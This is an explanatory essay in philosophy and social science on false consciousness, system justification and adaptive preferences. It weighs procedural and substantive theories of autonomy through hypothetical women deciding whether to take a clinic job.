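The philosopher Joseph Heath argued in *Ideology, Irrationality, and Collectively Self-Defeating Behavior* (2000) that critics of ideology are too quick to blame irrational beliefs when people together produce a result that none of them wants, since this can happen even when each person acts sensibly. If this is why people stay quiet, telling them what their true interests are will not help, because they already know.

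The political scientist James C. Scott collected evidence that many subordinates see through the official story. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he contrasted the "public transcript", how they behave in front of the powerful, with the "hidden transcript", what they say out of earshot. One of his examples is Aggy, an enslaved cook in the American South, whose master beat her daughter over a minor theft. Aggy kept silent until he left, then furiously told a white governess from the North about the day of reckoning she expected. The governess had never suspected such anger, and an observer who had only watched Aggy serve dinner could have thought she was contented. Kuran's model of preference falsification describes the same gap between public and private views.

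Scott's evidence shows that outward deference is a poor guide to belief, but not that nobody believes the official story. He distinguished a thick form of false consciousness, in which subordinates think their position is just, from a thin one, in which they only think it inevitable. He was sceptical of both, but allowed that the thick form might take hold in special conditions, such as when people are so closely watched and isolated that they have nowhere to talk, or when many of them can expect to have power over others in their turn. The second condition fits Ruth's town well, since her mother-in-law was once a daughter-in-law herself.

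Buchanan (2025), in *The Explanatory Power of Ideology*, argues that collective action problems do not make ideology redundant, because they arise only once people are thinking about acting. Buchanan describes three ways in which ideology can stop people from getting that far. It may convince them that the social order is natural and therefore unalterable. It may hide the order's injustice, for example by blaming the poor for their poverty. Or it may persuade them that they are too weak to change anything.

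The two explanations can therefore work together. In the example above, a woman who thinks that nature made wives for the home never compares 0.1 with 5. If an organiser convinces her that people made the rule, she makes the comparison and still stays quiet. If the organiser removes the penalty for defiance but doesn't change her belief, she stays quiet because she approves of the rule. The organiser may have to change both the belief and the penalty.

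Buchanan cites the behavior of revolutionaries as evidence. They spend a lot of effort telling people that inequality is a human creation, and their early attacks on police officers are often meant to show the masses that "We can hurt Them!" This suggests that revolutionaries, who have a strong interest in being right, think beliefs are part of the problem. They could be wrong, and people who believe they are powerless may be right. Buchanan adds that shared moral convictions can overcome the free-rider problem, because someone who thinks she has a duty to act may never ask whether acting benefits her. This requires a wider meaning of ideology than the critical one, since it includes the rebels' ideas.

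### Why would the oppressed adopt their rulers' ideas?

Buchanan's reply shows how such beliefs could matter if people had them, but it doesn't explain why people would have them. Rosen finds this the weakest part of the traditional theory, which holds that an unjust society produces the false beliefs it needs to survive. Biologists can say that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves, since they can also explain how longer-necked giraffes came to leave more offspring. Nobody has a comparable account of how a society acquires the beliefs that would preserve it, and Rosen sees no good evidence that societies generally acquire such beliefs.

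Jon Elster asked why the ruling ideas should be those of the ruling class. In *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, Kogelmann (2025) sharpens the question by imagining two pictures of society, R and O. R suits the rulers, contains errors and helps keep the oppressed in their position. O has none of those errors and serves the oppressed better. It is hard to see why an oppressed person would choose R if both were available.

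The usual answer is that O is not really available. Marx wrote that the class in control of material production also controls "the means of mental production", which would include schools, churches and newspapers. Rosen finds this odd because it has the rulers forming ideas to suit their interests while everyone else passively absorbs them. If interests shape the rulers' ideas, they should shape everyone else's too.

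Kogelmann thinks the answer is incomplete, first because owners compete with each other. Suppose that ten newspapers all print R and share 1,000 readers equally, but 400 of those readers would rather read O. Each paper has 100 readers, and one that switches to O could attract as many as 400. Its owner may belong to the same class as the other nine, but still has a good reason to switch. The owners could keep all ten papers printing R only if hardly any readers wanted O, and in that case control of the press does not explain R's popularity.

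This argument is weaker when there are few outlets. With two newspapers, each would already have 500 readers, and the one that switched would drop to 400. Kogelmann accepts that a small number of firms can sometimes collude. A government that can close a newspaper also removes the temptation to switch. The argument therefore fits a crowded and free press much better than a dictatorship, or a town with one church and one school.

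### What propaganda can do

Kogelmann's second argument does apply to dictatorships. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by the economist Maja Adena and colleagues, compares parts of Germany with better and worse access to radio, the Nazis' main propaganda tool. Greater access increased antisemitism, but only in areas that already had a history of it. In areas without that history, Kogelmann reports, a one-standard-deviation increase in radio availability (a standard measure of how much areas differ) led to 28 per cent fewer deportations of Jews and 45 per cent fewer letters to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi propaganda paper.

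Other studies found the same pattern. Russian television increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates in north-eastern Ukraine in 2014, but lowered it in precincts where such candidates had won less than 30 per cent at the previous election. In the 2000 American presidential election, access to Fox News increased support for George W. Bush by 2.6 per cent among Republicans and reduced it by 0.5 per cent among Democrats. Kogelmann concludes that propaganda mostly strengthens the views people already have. On this view, if the oppressed accept R when they hear it, they must already have been inclined towards it.

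These are good reasons to doubt that whoever controls a broadcaster controls what its audience believes. But they are indirect evidence about false consciousness, because the German broadcasts urged listeners to turn on a minority, not to accept their own subordination. The studies also measured how a new station affected people who were mostly adults with settled opinions, whereas Denise Meyerson, one of the philosophers Kogelmann is answering, had in mind a lifetime of conditioning that begins at school. And where propaganda works because people are already inclined towards its message, as in the areas with a history of antisemitism, that inclination may itself be the result of what priests and teachers said a generation earlier.

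### What a false belief can do for its holder

Kogelmann proposes that the oppressed often believe R because they benefit from believing it. He sets aside the benefit of pleasing the powerful, because people could get that by only pretending to believe R. To explain genuine belief, he needs benefits that pretending would not bring.

False consciousness can protect self-respect. Kogelmann imagines a boy whose parents keep making him miss his favourite activities so that his sister can get to hers, but never make her miss hers for his. He may well conclude that he matters less. A woman who gave up her career to raise children might feel the same, unless she believes that a woman's proper place is at home, in which case she won't think anyone has sacrificed her interests. Believing that a social order is inevitable can also spare people the pain of thinking about the life they might have had,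 like the pain of a footballer whose career ended in an accident.

The other benefit is motivation. Kogelmann borrows this idea from the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, who tried to explain why Americans and Europeans see poverty so differently.

| Belief | Americans who hold it | Europeans who hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The poor are trapped in poverty | 29% | 60% |
| Luck determines income | 30% | 54% |
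| The poor are lazy | about 60% | 26% |

Actual mobility differs much less. Between 1984 and 1999, 34 per cent of Americans in the middle fifth of incomes moved up into the top two fifths, compared with 31 per cent of Germans in the middle fifth. Bénabou and Tirole's explanation is that Americans can expect little help if they end up poor, so they have more use for a belief that motivates them to work. People who think that effort is rewarded then vote for less welfare spending, which makes the belief useful to the next generation too. Kogelmann extends this to a woman in a sexist society who believes that women ought to look feminine. She will find it easier to spend the time this takes, and will get better jobs and more invitations than a woman who resents it.

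The figures on mobility suggest that people on at least one continent are wrong about mobility in their own society, but they don't show which continent, or whether the poor are the ones who are wrong. They do show that beliefs can differ greatly from the facts even when no one censors the facts.

As with the fox and his grapes, however, a benefit is not evidence of false consciousness. Kogelmann points to motivated reasoning, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one would like to believe and to avoid the rest. For example, people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable genetic disorder, rarely get tested for it. Those who don't get tested greatly underestimate their risk and plan their retirement much as healthy people do. Those who test positive change their plans, so there are limits to how far people can believe what they wish.

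It has limits under oppression too. An enslaved person in the American South could hardly believe that the law treated everyone equally, since she saw evidence against it every day. But a woman whom the law barred from voting might still think that the sexes have different natural roles, because that claim is so vague that almost no evidence could refute it. The account predicts that false consciousness will mostly involve vague beliefs about nature and merit, not claims that daily life refutes. This prediction is worth testing, since Kogelmann has so far supported it with examples and with models built for another purpose.

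If he is right, correcting people's beliefs can hurt them. They would be best off in a just society, but while the unjust one lasts they are better off believing R than O. Suppose that an oppressed woman's life would be worth 10 in a just society, 4 in the present one if she believes R, and 2 in the present one if she believes O. A critic who converts her improves her prospects only if the conversion has more than a one in four chance of ending the unjust order, because 10 × ¼ + 2 × ¾ = 4. Converting one person almost never has that much effect. Kogelmann doesn't claim to know what critics should do, and he allows that knowing the truth might be good for her in itself. He also points out that people who benefit from R will stop listening when they hear O.

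### System justification

Kogelmann writes that he was sceptical of ideological explanations until he read the work of social psychologists. Much of that work goes back to John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji (1994), who argued in *The Role of Stereotyping in System-Justification and the Production of False Consciousness* that people are motivated to see existing arrangements as fair, even at a cost to themselves and their group. Their paper was theoretical and drew on other people's experiments. In one of these, Curt Hoffman and Nancy Hurst told students about a fictional planet where most members of one group worked in the city and most members of the other raised children. Individuals in both groups had the same mix of personality traits, but the students still came to see the child-raisers as more nurturing, especially if they had first had to explain why the groups did different work. The experiment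 shows how people invent natures to fit roles, but the students belonged to neither group, so it did not test whether people justify arrangements that disadvantage them.

Jost (1997) had women and men at Yale write down their thoughts on a topic and then decide how much they should be paid for it. The women paid themselves 18 per cent less than the men did, although judges who did not know who had written what found no difference in quality. This is rather good evidence on the epistemic side, because the judges provided a standard for saying that the women undervalued their work. It is weaker evidence about the origins of the low figure. The women may have absorbed a low opinion of women's work, or they may have learned that people dislike women who ask for more and asked for less out of tact.

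In 2003, Jost and colleagues tested a bolder prediction with five American national surveys. If people justify the system to relieve the discomfort of living under it, those who do worst under it should feel the most discomfort and therefore defend it most. Several results fitted this prediction. Low-income respondents were more likely than high-income ones to say that large pay differences are needed to make people work hard. Poorer Latinos were more likely than richer ones to trust government officials and to think that the government is run for the benefit of all.

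A larger test found little support for the prediction. *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (Mark Brandt, 2013) combined two long-running American surveys with the World Values Survey, for a total of 151,794 respondents, and compared people by income, education and other markers of status. On average, people of low status saw their system as about as legitimate as people of high status did, or as less legitimate. The relationship between status and perceived legitimacy was not reliably stronger in more unequal countries either, as it should have been if discomfort led people of low status to defend the system. Salvador Vargas-Salfate and colleagues (2018) studied nearly 15,000 people in 19 countries and likewise found no general tendency for people of low status to defend the system more.

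Brandt's result is a serious problem for the bold prediction, and anyone who cites the 2003 surveys should also cite it. But false consciousness can exist even if the poor defend the system less than the rich do. Suppose that 60 per cent of a country's rich and 40 per cent of its poor call its income gaps fair. The prediction fails, but those poor people may still have a false belief that works against them. If the percentages were reversed, the prediction would hold, but the poor people who call the gaps fair might be right.

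A survey can show what people say and how their answers vary with income or race. Asking people whether an income gap is fair does not establish whether it is, so a researcher needs independent grounds for calling their answer false. A single round of questions also cannot show that believing the gap is fair helps to keep it in place, or that the gap produced the belief. Some respondents may not mean what they say, particularly where criticising the government is dangerous. Others may have good reasons that the questionnaire did not ask about. For example, a poor family that fled a dictatorship might trust officials in Washington because it had known much worse ones.

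## Is a preference one's own if one endorses it on reflection?

If a friend points out to C that she stopped wanting the clinic job only after years with no chance of getting it, C may say that she has thought about it and is glad she stopped. Many philosophers would give that answer a lot of weight. On a procedural account of autonomy, whether a preference is a person's own depends on how she formed it or whether she endorses it, not on what she prefers.

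### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known version of this idea in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette (a first-order desire) may also wish he didn't want one (a second-order desire). Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves him to act, and a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will. This is more than wanting to have the desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to act on it.

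Frankfurt then compares two addicts who will take the drug whatever they think about it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. He wants his desire to abstain to win, so he can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it began to fade. His will is not free, since the craving would win even if he turned against it, but Frankfurt says that he takes the drug freely because he has made that will his own. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the pair is unusual because neither man has control over what he does, yet they differ in whether it expresses who they are.

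Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers adopted his theory as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Suppose Ruth turned the job down to avoid a row. To judge whether the refusal is her own, her friend would need to know whether Ruth wants that motive to decide the matter. The refusal is hers if she thinks family peace should come first, but if she despises her timidity, she resembles the unwilling addict and the refusal is not fully hers. B is more like the willing addict because she has always preferred being at home and stays for that reason, though her relatives' penalty would probably have kept her there even without that preference.

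But people can endorse their motives under a threat. An armed robber's victim presumably wants her desire to stay alive to win over her desire to keep her wallet, but she does not hand the wallet over freely. Similarly, A may calmly decide that the job isn't worth the rows and be content to act on that thought, although only the penalty stops her from accepting. An observer can use second-order volitions to identify a conflict within a person, but has to examine separately what other people are threatening to do.

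### What a person thinks is worth doing

Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), thinks the important contrast is between desiring something and valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his opponent's face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in doing it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life, and she acts freely to the extent that these values move her.

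Watson doesn't count every attitude a person learned at home as one of her values. Someone's upbringing alone may make her feel guilty at the thought of moving away from her family, even though she doesn't judge that she ought to stay. Someone else may recoil from divorce while seeing no justification for staying married. Such feelings are easy to mistake for values because people express them in moral language. The newly married woman can't shake off the disgust at sex that her family taught her, but she thinks sex is a good part of marriage, so the disgust is not one of her values, however long she has had it.

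To apply this to Ruth, her friend would have to find out what Ruth is prepared to defend when she is calm, preferably without her mother-in-law present. If Ruth feels sick with guilt whenever she pictures herself at the front desk but sees nothing wrong with wives working, then guilt is keeping her at home and her refusal does not express her values. Her refusal does express them if she would defend being at home with her children as the better life. This is probably an easier inquiry than Frankfurt's, because few people have opinions about which of their desires should move them, but, as Watson says, people do ask which course of action is most worth pursuing.

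### How she came to endorse it

Ruth's relatives may have taught her what to defend. Gerald Dworkin tried to deal with this by adding a requirement he called procedural independence. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) holds that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and the process of identifying meets certain procedural constraints. In a later wording, which Vice (1999) quotes in *Personal Autonomy*, no influence may have made the process "in some way alien to the individual".

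Hypnosis would presumably break this rule, and an ordinary argument with a friend would not. The rule gives little help with cases in between, because it doesn't explain what makes an influence alien, which is what Ruth's friend wanted to know. Ruth's endorsement looks suspect if she approves of staying at home because her family kept her from meeting any wife who worked, but it looks fine if she approves because she admired her mother. The friend needs to know how Ruth came to approve, and also needs a way to tell which reasons make her endorsement suspect. Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly fall short of autonomy.

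In 1991, John Christman proposed a historical test for whether a desire is a person's own, which Mele (1993) quotes in full in *History and Personal Autonomy*. The desire is her own if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

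The words "would not have resisted" are meant for people like C, who did not notice the change. Suppose someone had told her at thirty that she talked about the clinic less each year because she was losing hope. Her present preference is her own if she would have been relieved to hear this, but not if she would have resisted losing the wish. Her gladness today doesn't settle the matter, because she has already changed. Her friend has to guess how a younger C would have reacted.

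Mele noticed that the test required a person to be rational only in reflecting on how her desire developed. Suppose Ruth sensibly decided at twenty-five to stay at home while her children were small. Ten years after they left, she is still at home and can give no reason for it, but she passes the test. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he also wanted to require some rationality in the present.

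Christman's 2009 revision focuses more on how the person would react now. Quante (2012) lists its five conditions in *Autonomous by default*. The person must be competent to act on the commitment and generally able to reflect on it critically. The other three conditions concern an imagined case in which she reflects on it at length, in a variety of conditions and with an adequate account of how it arose. She must not then be alienated from it, which means feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. Nor may anything distort her reflection. The alienation condition is narrower than Enoch's value of non-alienation because it concerns how she would react, not whether she actually lives by her own commitments. Christman offers the conditions as generally sufficient for autonomy, so failing one gives reason to doubt autonomy but does not disprove it.

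Ruth's friend would have to tell her the whole story, including what her mother-in-law said to the sisters-in-law and why the visits to the cousin stopped. Ruth might be so angry that she could no longer think of staying at home as her own plan. Or she might shrug and say that of course they wanted her at home, and so did she, in which case she passes. The "variety of conditions" matters because she might answer differently on the afternoon after a quarrel.

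Christman stopped requiring people to identify with their commitments because he thought "identify" was ambiguous. If it means only recognising a trait as one's own, an addict identifies with his craving, but if it means approving of the trait wholeheartedly, hardly anyone would be autonomous, since most people find parts of themselves slightly embarrassing. Quante replies that "alienated" has the same problem. If mild regret is enough for alienation, Christman's test is as demanding as the one it replaced. If only deep alienation counts, a person fails only when she can hardly present a settled sense of herself to anyone, and that seems too lenient. Most people are somewhere in between, probably including Ruth. Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous and look for specific grounds to doubt it. Ruth's friend could sensibly start there, but she would still have to decide which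 grounds are good ones.

### The deferential wife

The philosopher Thomas Hill described a woman whose case is a problem for all of these accounts. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, she buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She moves to a new city for his job and treats her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. He does not defer to her about other things in return. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. The philosopher Andrea Westlund finds the woman's lack of ambivalence remarkable.

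The deferential wife wants her desire to please her husband to guide her actions, so she passes Frankfurt's test. She also passes Watson's, because in a calm moment she would say that a good wife serves her husband. If someone tells her that her mother trained her to be this way, she may well feel grateful, and she would then pass Christman's test too. Many feminist philosophers still do not believe that she governs her own life.

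One explanation is that the same upbringing taught her both to defer and to approve of deferring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that oppression may taint a person's reflective judgements just as much as the decisions those judgements are about. Paul Benson raised this objection to Christman's historical test, using the case of an eighteen-year-old student. She has good marks and many friends, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and she spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. She has absorbed these standards so deeply that she probably would not have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquiring them. Christman could say that her upbringing distorted her reflection, but he would then have to explain why an upbringing that teaches girls to be ambitious does not do the same.

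Appealing to higher-order approval doesn't settle whether a preference is one's own. If the wife's approval of her deference needs checking, so does her approval of that approval, and there is no obvious place to stop. Frankfurt anticipated this regress. He answered that when someone commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question remains. Watson found this arbitrary. Second-order desires are only more desires, he argued, so adding them "is just to increase the number of contenders", and a person may care as little about which of them wins as someone who never considers his cravings cares about which of those wins.

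Watson gives a better account of where reflection stops. A person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others that she keeps, and if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint left. This explains why her questioning has to end somewhere, but it does not make the values she keeps any more her own. The deferential wife, for example, may have taken hers from her husband.

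A manipulator could also install the whole structure at once. Suppose a hypnotist works on an ambitious woman overnight, and she wakes up wanting to defer to her husband, wanting to want it, and thinking it the best life for a wife. Her state of mind now matches that of Hill's wife. If autonomy depends only on how her present desires fit together, she is autonomous. In a footnote, Frankfurt considers a willing addict whose addiction somebody else deliberately caused. He says that the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for a light going on. He may be right about blame, but that is a poor reason to think that the hypnotised woman's new preference is her own.

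Theories that take her history into account handle this case better, because she would presumably be horrified to learn about the hypnotist. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats this turn to procedure, in Dworkin, Christman and Mele, as a response to the regress as well. But a thorough hypnotist would also make her grateful for the hypnosis. Christman would then have to say that the hypnosis was distorting her reflection, and nearly everyone would agree. People would agree much less about a childhood in Ruth's town, which may produce the same gratitude over twenty years without anyone intending it.

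### Being able to answer for oneself

Westlund thinks that an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable for her commitments when other people challenge them, and that the deferential wife lacks this disposition even though she approves of her own desires. If someone asks the deferential wife why the couple moved, she will give her husband's reasons. If asked why his reasons should settle it, she will probably fall back on them again. In her *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund writes that she was never strongly tempted by the idea of a "true" self that has to be in charge. She thinks that owning a motive means being responsible for it, so where the motive came from matters less.

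This also avoids the regress, since nobody has to find a further desire that approves of the last one. Westlund compares two fundamentalist women who accept a subordinate position and live in the same way. One is prepared to listen to critics and respond to them, even though they don't convince her, and the other is not. On Westlund's account, only the first woman is autonomous.

Ruth's friend could learn a lot by disagreeing with her, perhaps by asking whether she would want her daughter to turn down such a job. Ruth passes the test if she takes the question seriously, whatever she concludes. But she needs to be able to answer safely, and a shy woman may have thought hard about her life and still be bad at arguing about it. Westlund partly allows for this, since she says people can show their responsiveness in different ways.

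Someone can answer fluently even if an unjust order has shaped their views. Mary Ward, who wrote a manifesto against votes for women, was presumably ready to defend it. She could therefore be autonomous by Westlund's standard and still have false consciousness, because someone can take full responsibility for a false belief. So a friend who hears a good argument from Ruth has not ruled out false consciousness.

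Benson thinks some people cannot answer for themselves because they have lost the sense that they are worth listening to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example of an excitable, imaginative woman who is prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a doctor, treats her as mentally unstable. She trusts him, and the medical establishment of the day agrees with him, so she comes to think of herself as incompetent. She can still reason well, and she accepts this view of herself because she thinks there are good grounds for it. Benson concludes that she has lost her autonomy because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does. Ruth's friend should worry more if Ruth says it isn't for her to have views about such things than if she says the clinic is a silly idea.

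In his chapter in Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), Benson applies this to Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian jurist and Nobel laureate. The state deprived her of many basic rights and of her livelihood as a judge and lawyer, but Benson counts her as autonomous because she plainly claims the authority to speak for herself. He thinks the same restrictions may have made other Iranian women passive and unsure of themselves. He adds that a woman who loses autonomy in this way keeps her equal moral worth and her right to take part in politics.

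The eighteen-year-old student is still a problem for Benson. She may feel entirely competent to answer for her beauty treatments, because she judges them by the fashion industry's standards and thinks those are the right ones. Diana Meyers would ask instead what the student is able to do, because Meyers describes autonomy as a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself. She thinks the authentic self develops as a person uses these skills. In her view, Western girls tend to get more practice at discovering what they feel than at deciding who to be and acting on it, while boys tend to get the opposite.

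Meyers also distinguishes deciding well in particular situations from deciding large questions, such as whether to have a career or become a mother. Ruth may be very good at handling particular situations. She runs a household, deals with difficult relatives and knows what she thinks about schools. But she may never have considered whether to be a housewife, like the people Mill described, to whom only customary inclinations occur. Her friend would need to know whether she has ever seriously imagined a week at the clinic.

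This account at least has a practical use. Meyers discusses education programmes for women in places that practise female genital cutting. One invited women to explore their feelings about their own sexuality. Another asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. These exercises let people practise reflecting and reach their own conclusions. A friend could do something similar for Ruth by arranging lunch with the clinic's current receptionist. The student with the beauty treatments might also benefit from such exercises, but if she is just as keen on the treatments afterwards, Meyers has no further grounds for calling her choice someone else's.

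### What is gained by not judging what people want

On procedural accounts, autonomous people can want very different things. A woman can autonomously prefer religious obedience to a career, or caring for her parents to living alone, and a philosopher's dislike of her choice does not prove that it is not her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as keeping self-rule separate from right rule.

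The philosopher Marilyn Friedman thinks that even a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage may be acting autonomously, if those beliefs are what she most deeply cares about. Friedman admits that coercion makes people's reflections a less reliable guide to what they care about. She also thinks that such a woman only passes a threshold for autonomy, and is less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. This last qualification makes autonomy depend a little on the content of a person's preferences, as well as on whether she endorses them.

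Procedural accounts also rely on values. Meyers, in her chapter of Veltman and Piper, distinguishes theories that restrict what autonomous people may choose from theories that use values to describe how they choose. She puts her own account and Westlund's in the second group. Even if reflecting properly requires self-respect, someone who has it can still choose a very traditional life.

The more thoroughly social pressure has shaped people's values, the less their endorsement of a choice shows about whether they would have made it without that pressure. Suppose that 100 women in a town turn down jobs, and that half of them would have done so without any pressure. If the pressure has changed what the women do but not much of what they think, perhaps 45 of those who would have turned down jobs anyway endorse their choice, along with 10 of the others. The chance that a woman who endorses her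 choice would have made it anyway is then 82 per cent (45 out of 55). If the pressure has also changed the women's values, so that 40 of the others endorse their choice, the figure falls to 53 per cent (45 out of 85), barely above the 50 per cent for the whole group. A preference can still be a woman's own even if she would not have had it without pressure.

The procedural accounts still seem the better guide to whether anybody may overrule Ruth. If they are wrong about her, she keeps a decision that she might have made differently in a fairer town, whereas if an account that judges what she wants is wrong, somebody else may take the decision away from her. But asking whether the deferential wife endorses her life is not enough to explain what is missing from it. Even the better replies help only if she is inarticulate, unsure of her own worth or unpractised at reflecting, so a confident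 and thoughtful deferential wife would meet all their conditions.

In *Ghost-written lives*, Garnett (2023) thinks the problem is that another person rules her, and that it is a mistake to look for an authentic self that has failed to govern. Hill located the problem in how she sees herself. In *Self-respect reconsidered* (2012), he recalls having thought that such a person fails to appreciate her equal basic rights, either because she doesn't realize she is an equal or because she values that status less than she should. The words "than she should" bring in a moral standard that she may not accept.

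## Does what a person wants decide whether the want is authentic?

If a thoughtful, self-assured wife can defer to her husband in everything and still pass the tests of reflection, the problem may be what she wants. Substantive accounts of autonomy use moral or evaluative standards to decide whether a preference is autonomous. On the strongest of these accounts, the content of some preferences prevents them from being fully a person's own, however she formed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives preferences for slavery or subservience as examples. The philosopher Anita Superson argues that wanting one's own oppression is irrational because it does not fit with a proper sense of one's moral worth.

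Ruth's friend would have to work out exactly what Ruth wants. Plenty of people with a proper sense of their worth like being at home. Superson would have reason to doubt the want only if Ruth wants to stay there because she thinks a wife's wishes count for less than other people's.

### Women who took risks with contraception

In 2000, the philosopher Natalie Stoljar gave the best-known argument for bringing moral standards into accounts of autonomy. She started from what she called the feminist intuition, that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous". Lee (2022) explains in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* how Stoljar supported this intuition with Kristin Luker's book *Taking Chances*. Luker wanted to know why women who could easily get contraception and knew how to use it had unwanted pregnancies and then abortions. She argued that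 they had weighed the benefits and drawbacks of contraception and decided to take the risk, even though their behavior could seem irrational.

Some of those drawbacks came from norms that the women described in interviews. They said it was unseemly for a woman to plan for sex, that sex before marriage was wrong, and that having children made a woman worthier. Some also thought it normal for a woman to bargain for marriage by proving to a man or his family that she was fertile.

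Suppose that using contraception for a month is a 3-point burden for a woman, mostly because it forces her to admit that she is planning to have sex. Going without it brings a 5 per cent chance of a pregnancy that would be a 50-point burden, so the risk is a burden of 2.5 points on average. She does better by taking the risk. If she did not think it unseemly to plan for sex, contraception might be only a 1-point burden, and she would use it. Luker defended the women's reasoning, whereas Stoljar objected to the norm against planning for sex, which accounts for most of the 3 points.

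Stoljar thought that Luker's women would pass the usual procedural tests, since their attitudes were coherent and they endorsed their own motives. But she argued that a woman who thinks motherhood makes her worthier is mistaken, and cannot see the mistake because she has absorbed the norm. According to Stoljar, such a woman lacks normative competence, which requires true beliefs about the relevant norms and the ability to reflect critically on one's decisions.

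Elizabeth Sperry objects that Stoljar was too quick to assume the women had absorbed these norms. A woman who wanted to marry in the 1960s, when she had strong economic reasons to do so, may have known that men would value her more if she proved her fertility. She would then be dealing with men's beliefs without sharing them, much as A puts up with her relatives' views about wives. One of Luker's interviewees stopped using contraception because being responsible for it kept her from enjoying sex. Sperry reads her decision as a protest against the norms. Lee agrees that some may not have absorbed the norms, but thinks Stoljar's account could still be right about those who did.

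Lee's own objection concerns a man Meyers describes, who expects to overpower his wife, sometimes beats her to remind her of her place, and respects himself for it. Like Luker's women, he has absorbed a false norm and can't see that it is false, so by Stoljar's standard he is no more autonomous than they are. Lee finds this implausible. If the man stopped beating his wife, some people might think him soft, but a woman who used contraception could lose her reputation and her chance of marrying.

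Lee is right that the man has much more freedom to change. But that is a difference in what each of them could do and what they would lose by doing it, and both may still have absorbed their wants from other people without question. Saying so would not excuse the man, because a person can be to blame for acting on a desire that they merely absorbed.

Stoljar has since changed her position. In her chapter in Veltman and Piper, she says her earlier paper treated two separate ideas as one. The first is that certain preferences are non-autonomous because of their content, and the second is that an autonomous person must be able to recognise the right norms, though she could recognise them and still choose badly. Stoljar still thinks an account of autonomy needs moral standards to explain what is wrong when people want their own oppression, but she no longer thinks those standards have to apply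 to the content of what they want.

### Would full information help?

D wanted the clinic job as soon as she saw the rota. If everyone who wanted too little for herself were like D, a friend could help just by supplying the facts. Many philosophers have proposed that a person's real interests are whatever she would choose if she were fully informed and reasoning well.

Susan Babbitt argued in 1993 that Hill's deferential wife would still choose deference even if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned perfectly about means and ends, and could vividly imagine the consequences of each choice. Babbitt's reason is that the wife sees being inferior to men as part of who she is. The wife could picture an independent woman's week in complete detail and feel that it had nothing to do with her. Before she could choose what is in her interest, she would need a conversion in her sense of self, so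 that "habitual servility" no longer defined it.

This seems realistic, and it may explain why information alone so rarely leads people to leave bad marriages. But it is hard to see what could count as evidence against it. If the wife learns everything and still defers, Babbitt will say that the wife's sense of self is damaged, and the wife will say that she has considered the alternatives and likes her life. Babbitt can settle the disagreement only by claiming that an autonomous life is better for the wife than a subservient one. That is a claim about what is good for the wife, which some philosophers think was the right thing to argue about from the start.

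### Learning to want little

The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want little, because wanting more only brings disappointment. This is a problem for anyone who measures well-being by how much of what people want they have. Suppose a woman wants ten things and has four of them. If she stops wanting five of the six she lacks, she has four of the five things she wants. Her score doubles from 40 to 80 per cent even though she is as poor as before.

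Sen's most striking evidence is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group. The widows may have stopped expecting to feel well, or they may have known they were ill but seen no point in telling a stranger, which would make them more like A than C. Either way, a health officer who used complaints to decide who most needed a doctor would have put the widowers first.

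The philosopher Martha Nussbaum concludes in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001) that some existing preferences are "actually bad bases for social policy". She proposes starting from a list of central human capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, such as stay healthy, be safe from violence and get an education. She acknowledges that many people have preferred not to grant women some of these capabilities, and that many women have not wanted them for themselves.

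Nussbaum gives the example of Vasanti, a poor woman in India who stayed with a husband who beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse "painful and bad, but, still, a part of women's lot in life". Nussbaum compares her with people who give up hopeless ambitions, such as a short person who stops wanting to play basketball or someone with a weak voice who stops wanting to sing opera. All of them adjusted their wants to fit what they could get. Vasanti's case is different because everybody has a right not to be beaten, while nobody has a right to an opera career. Nussbaum therefore thinks we need a theory of what people are entitled to in order to identify the troubling cases.

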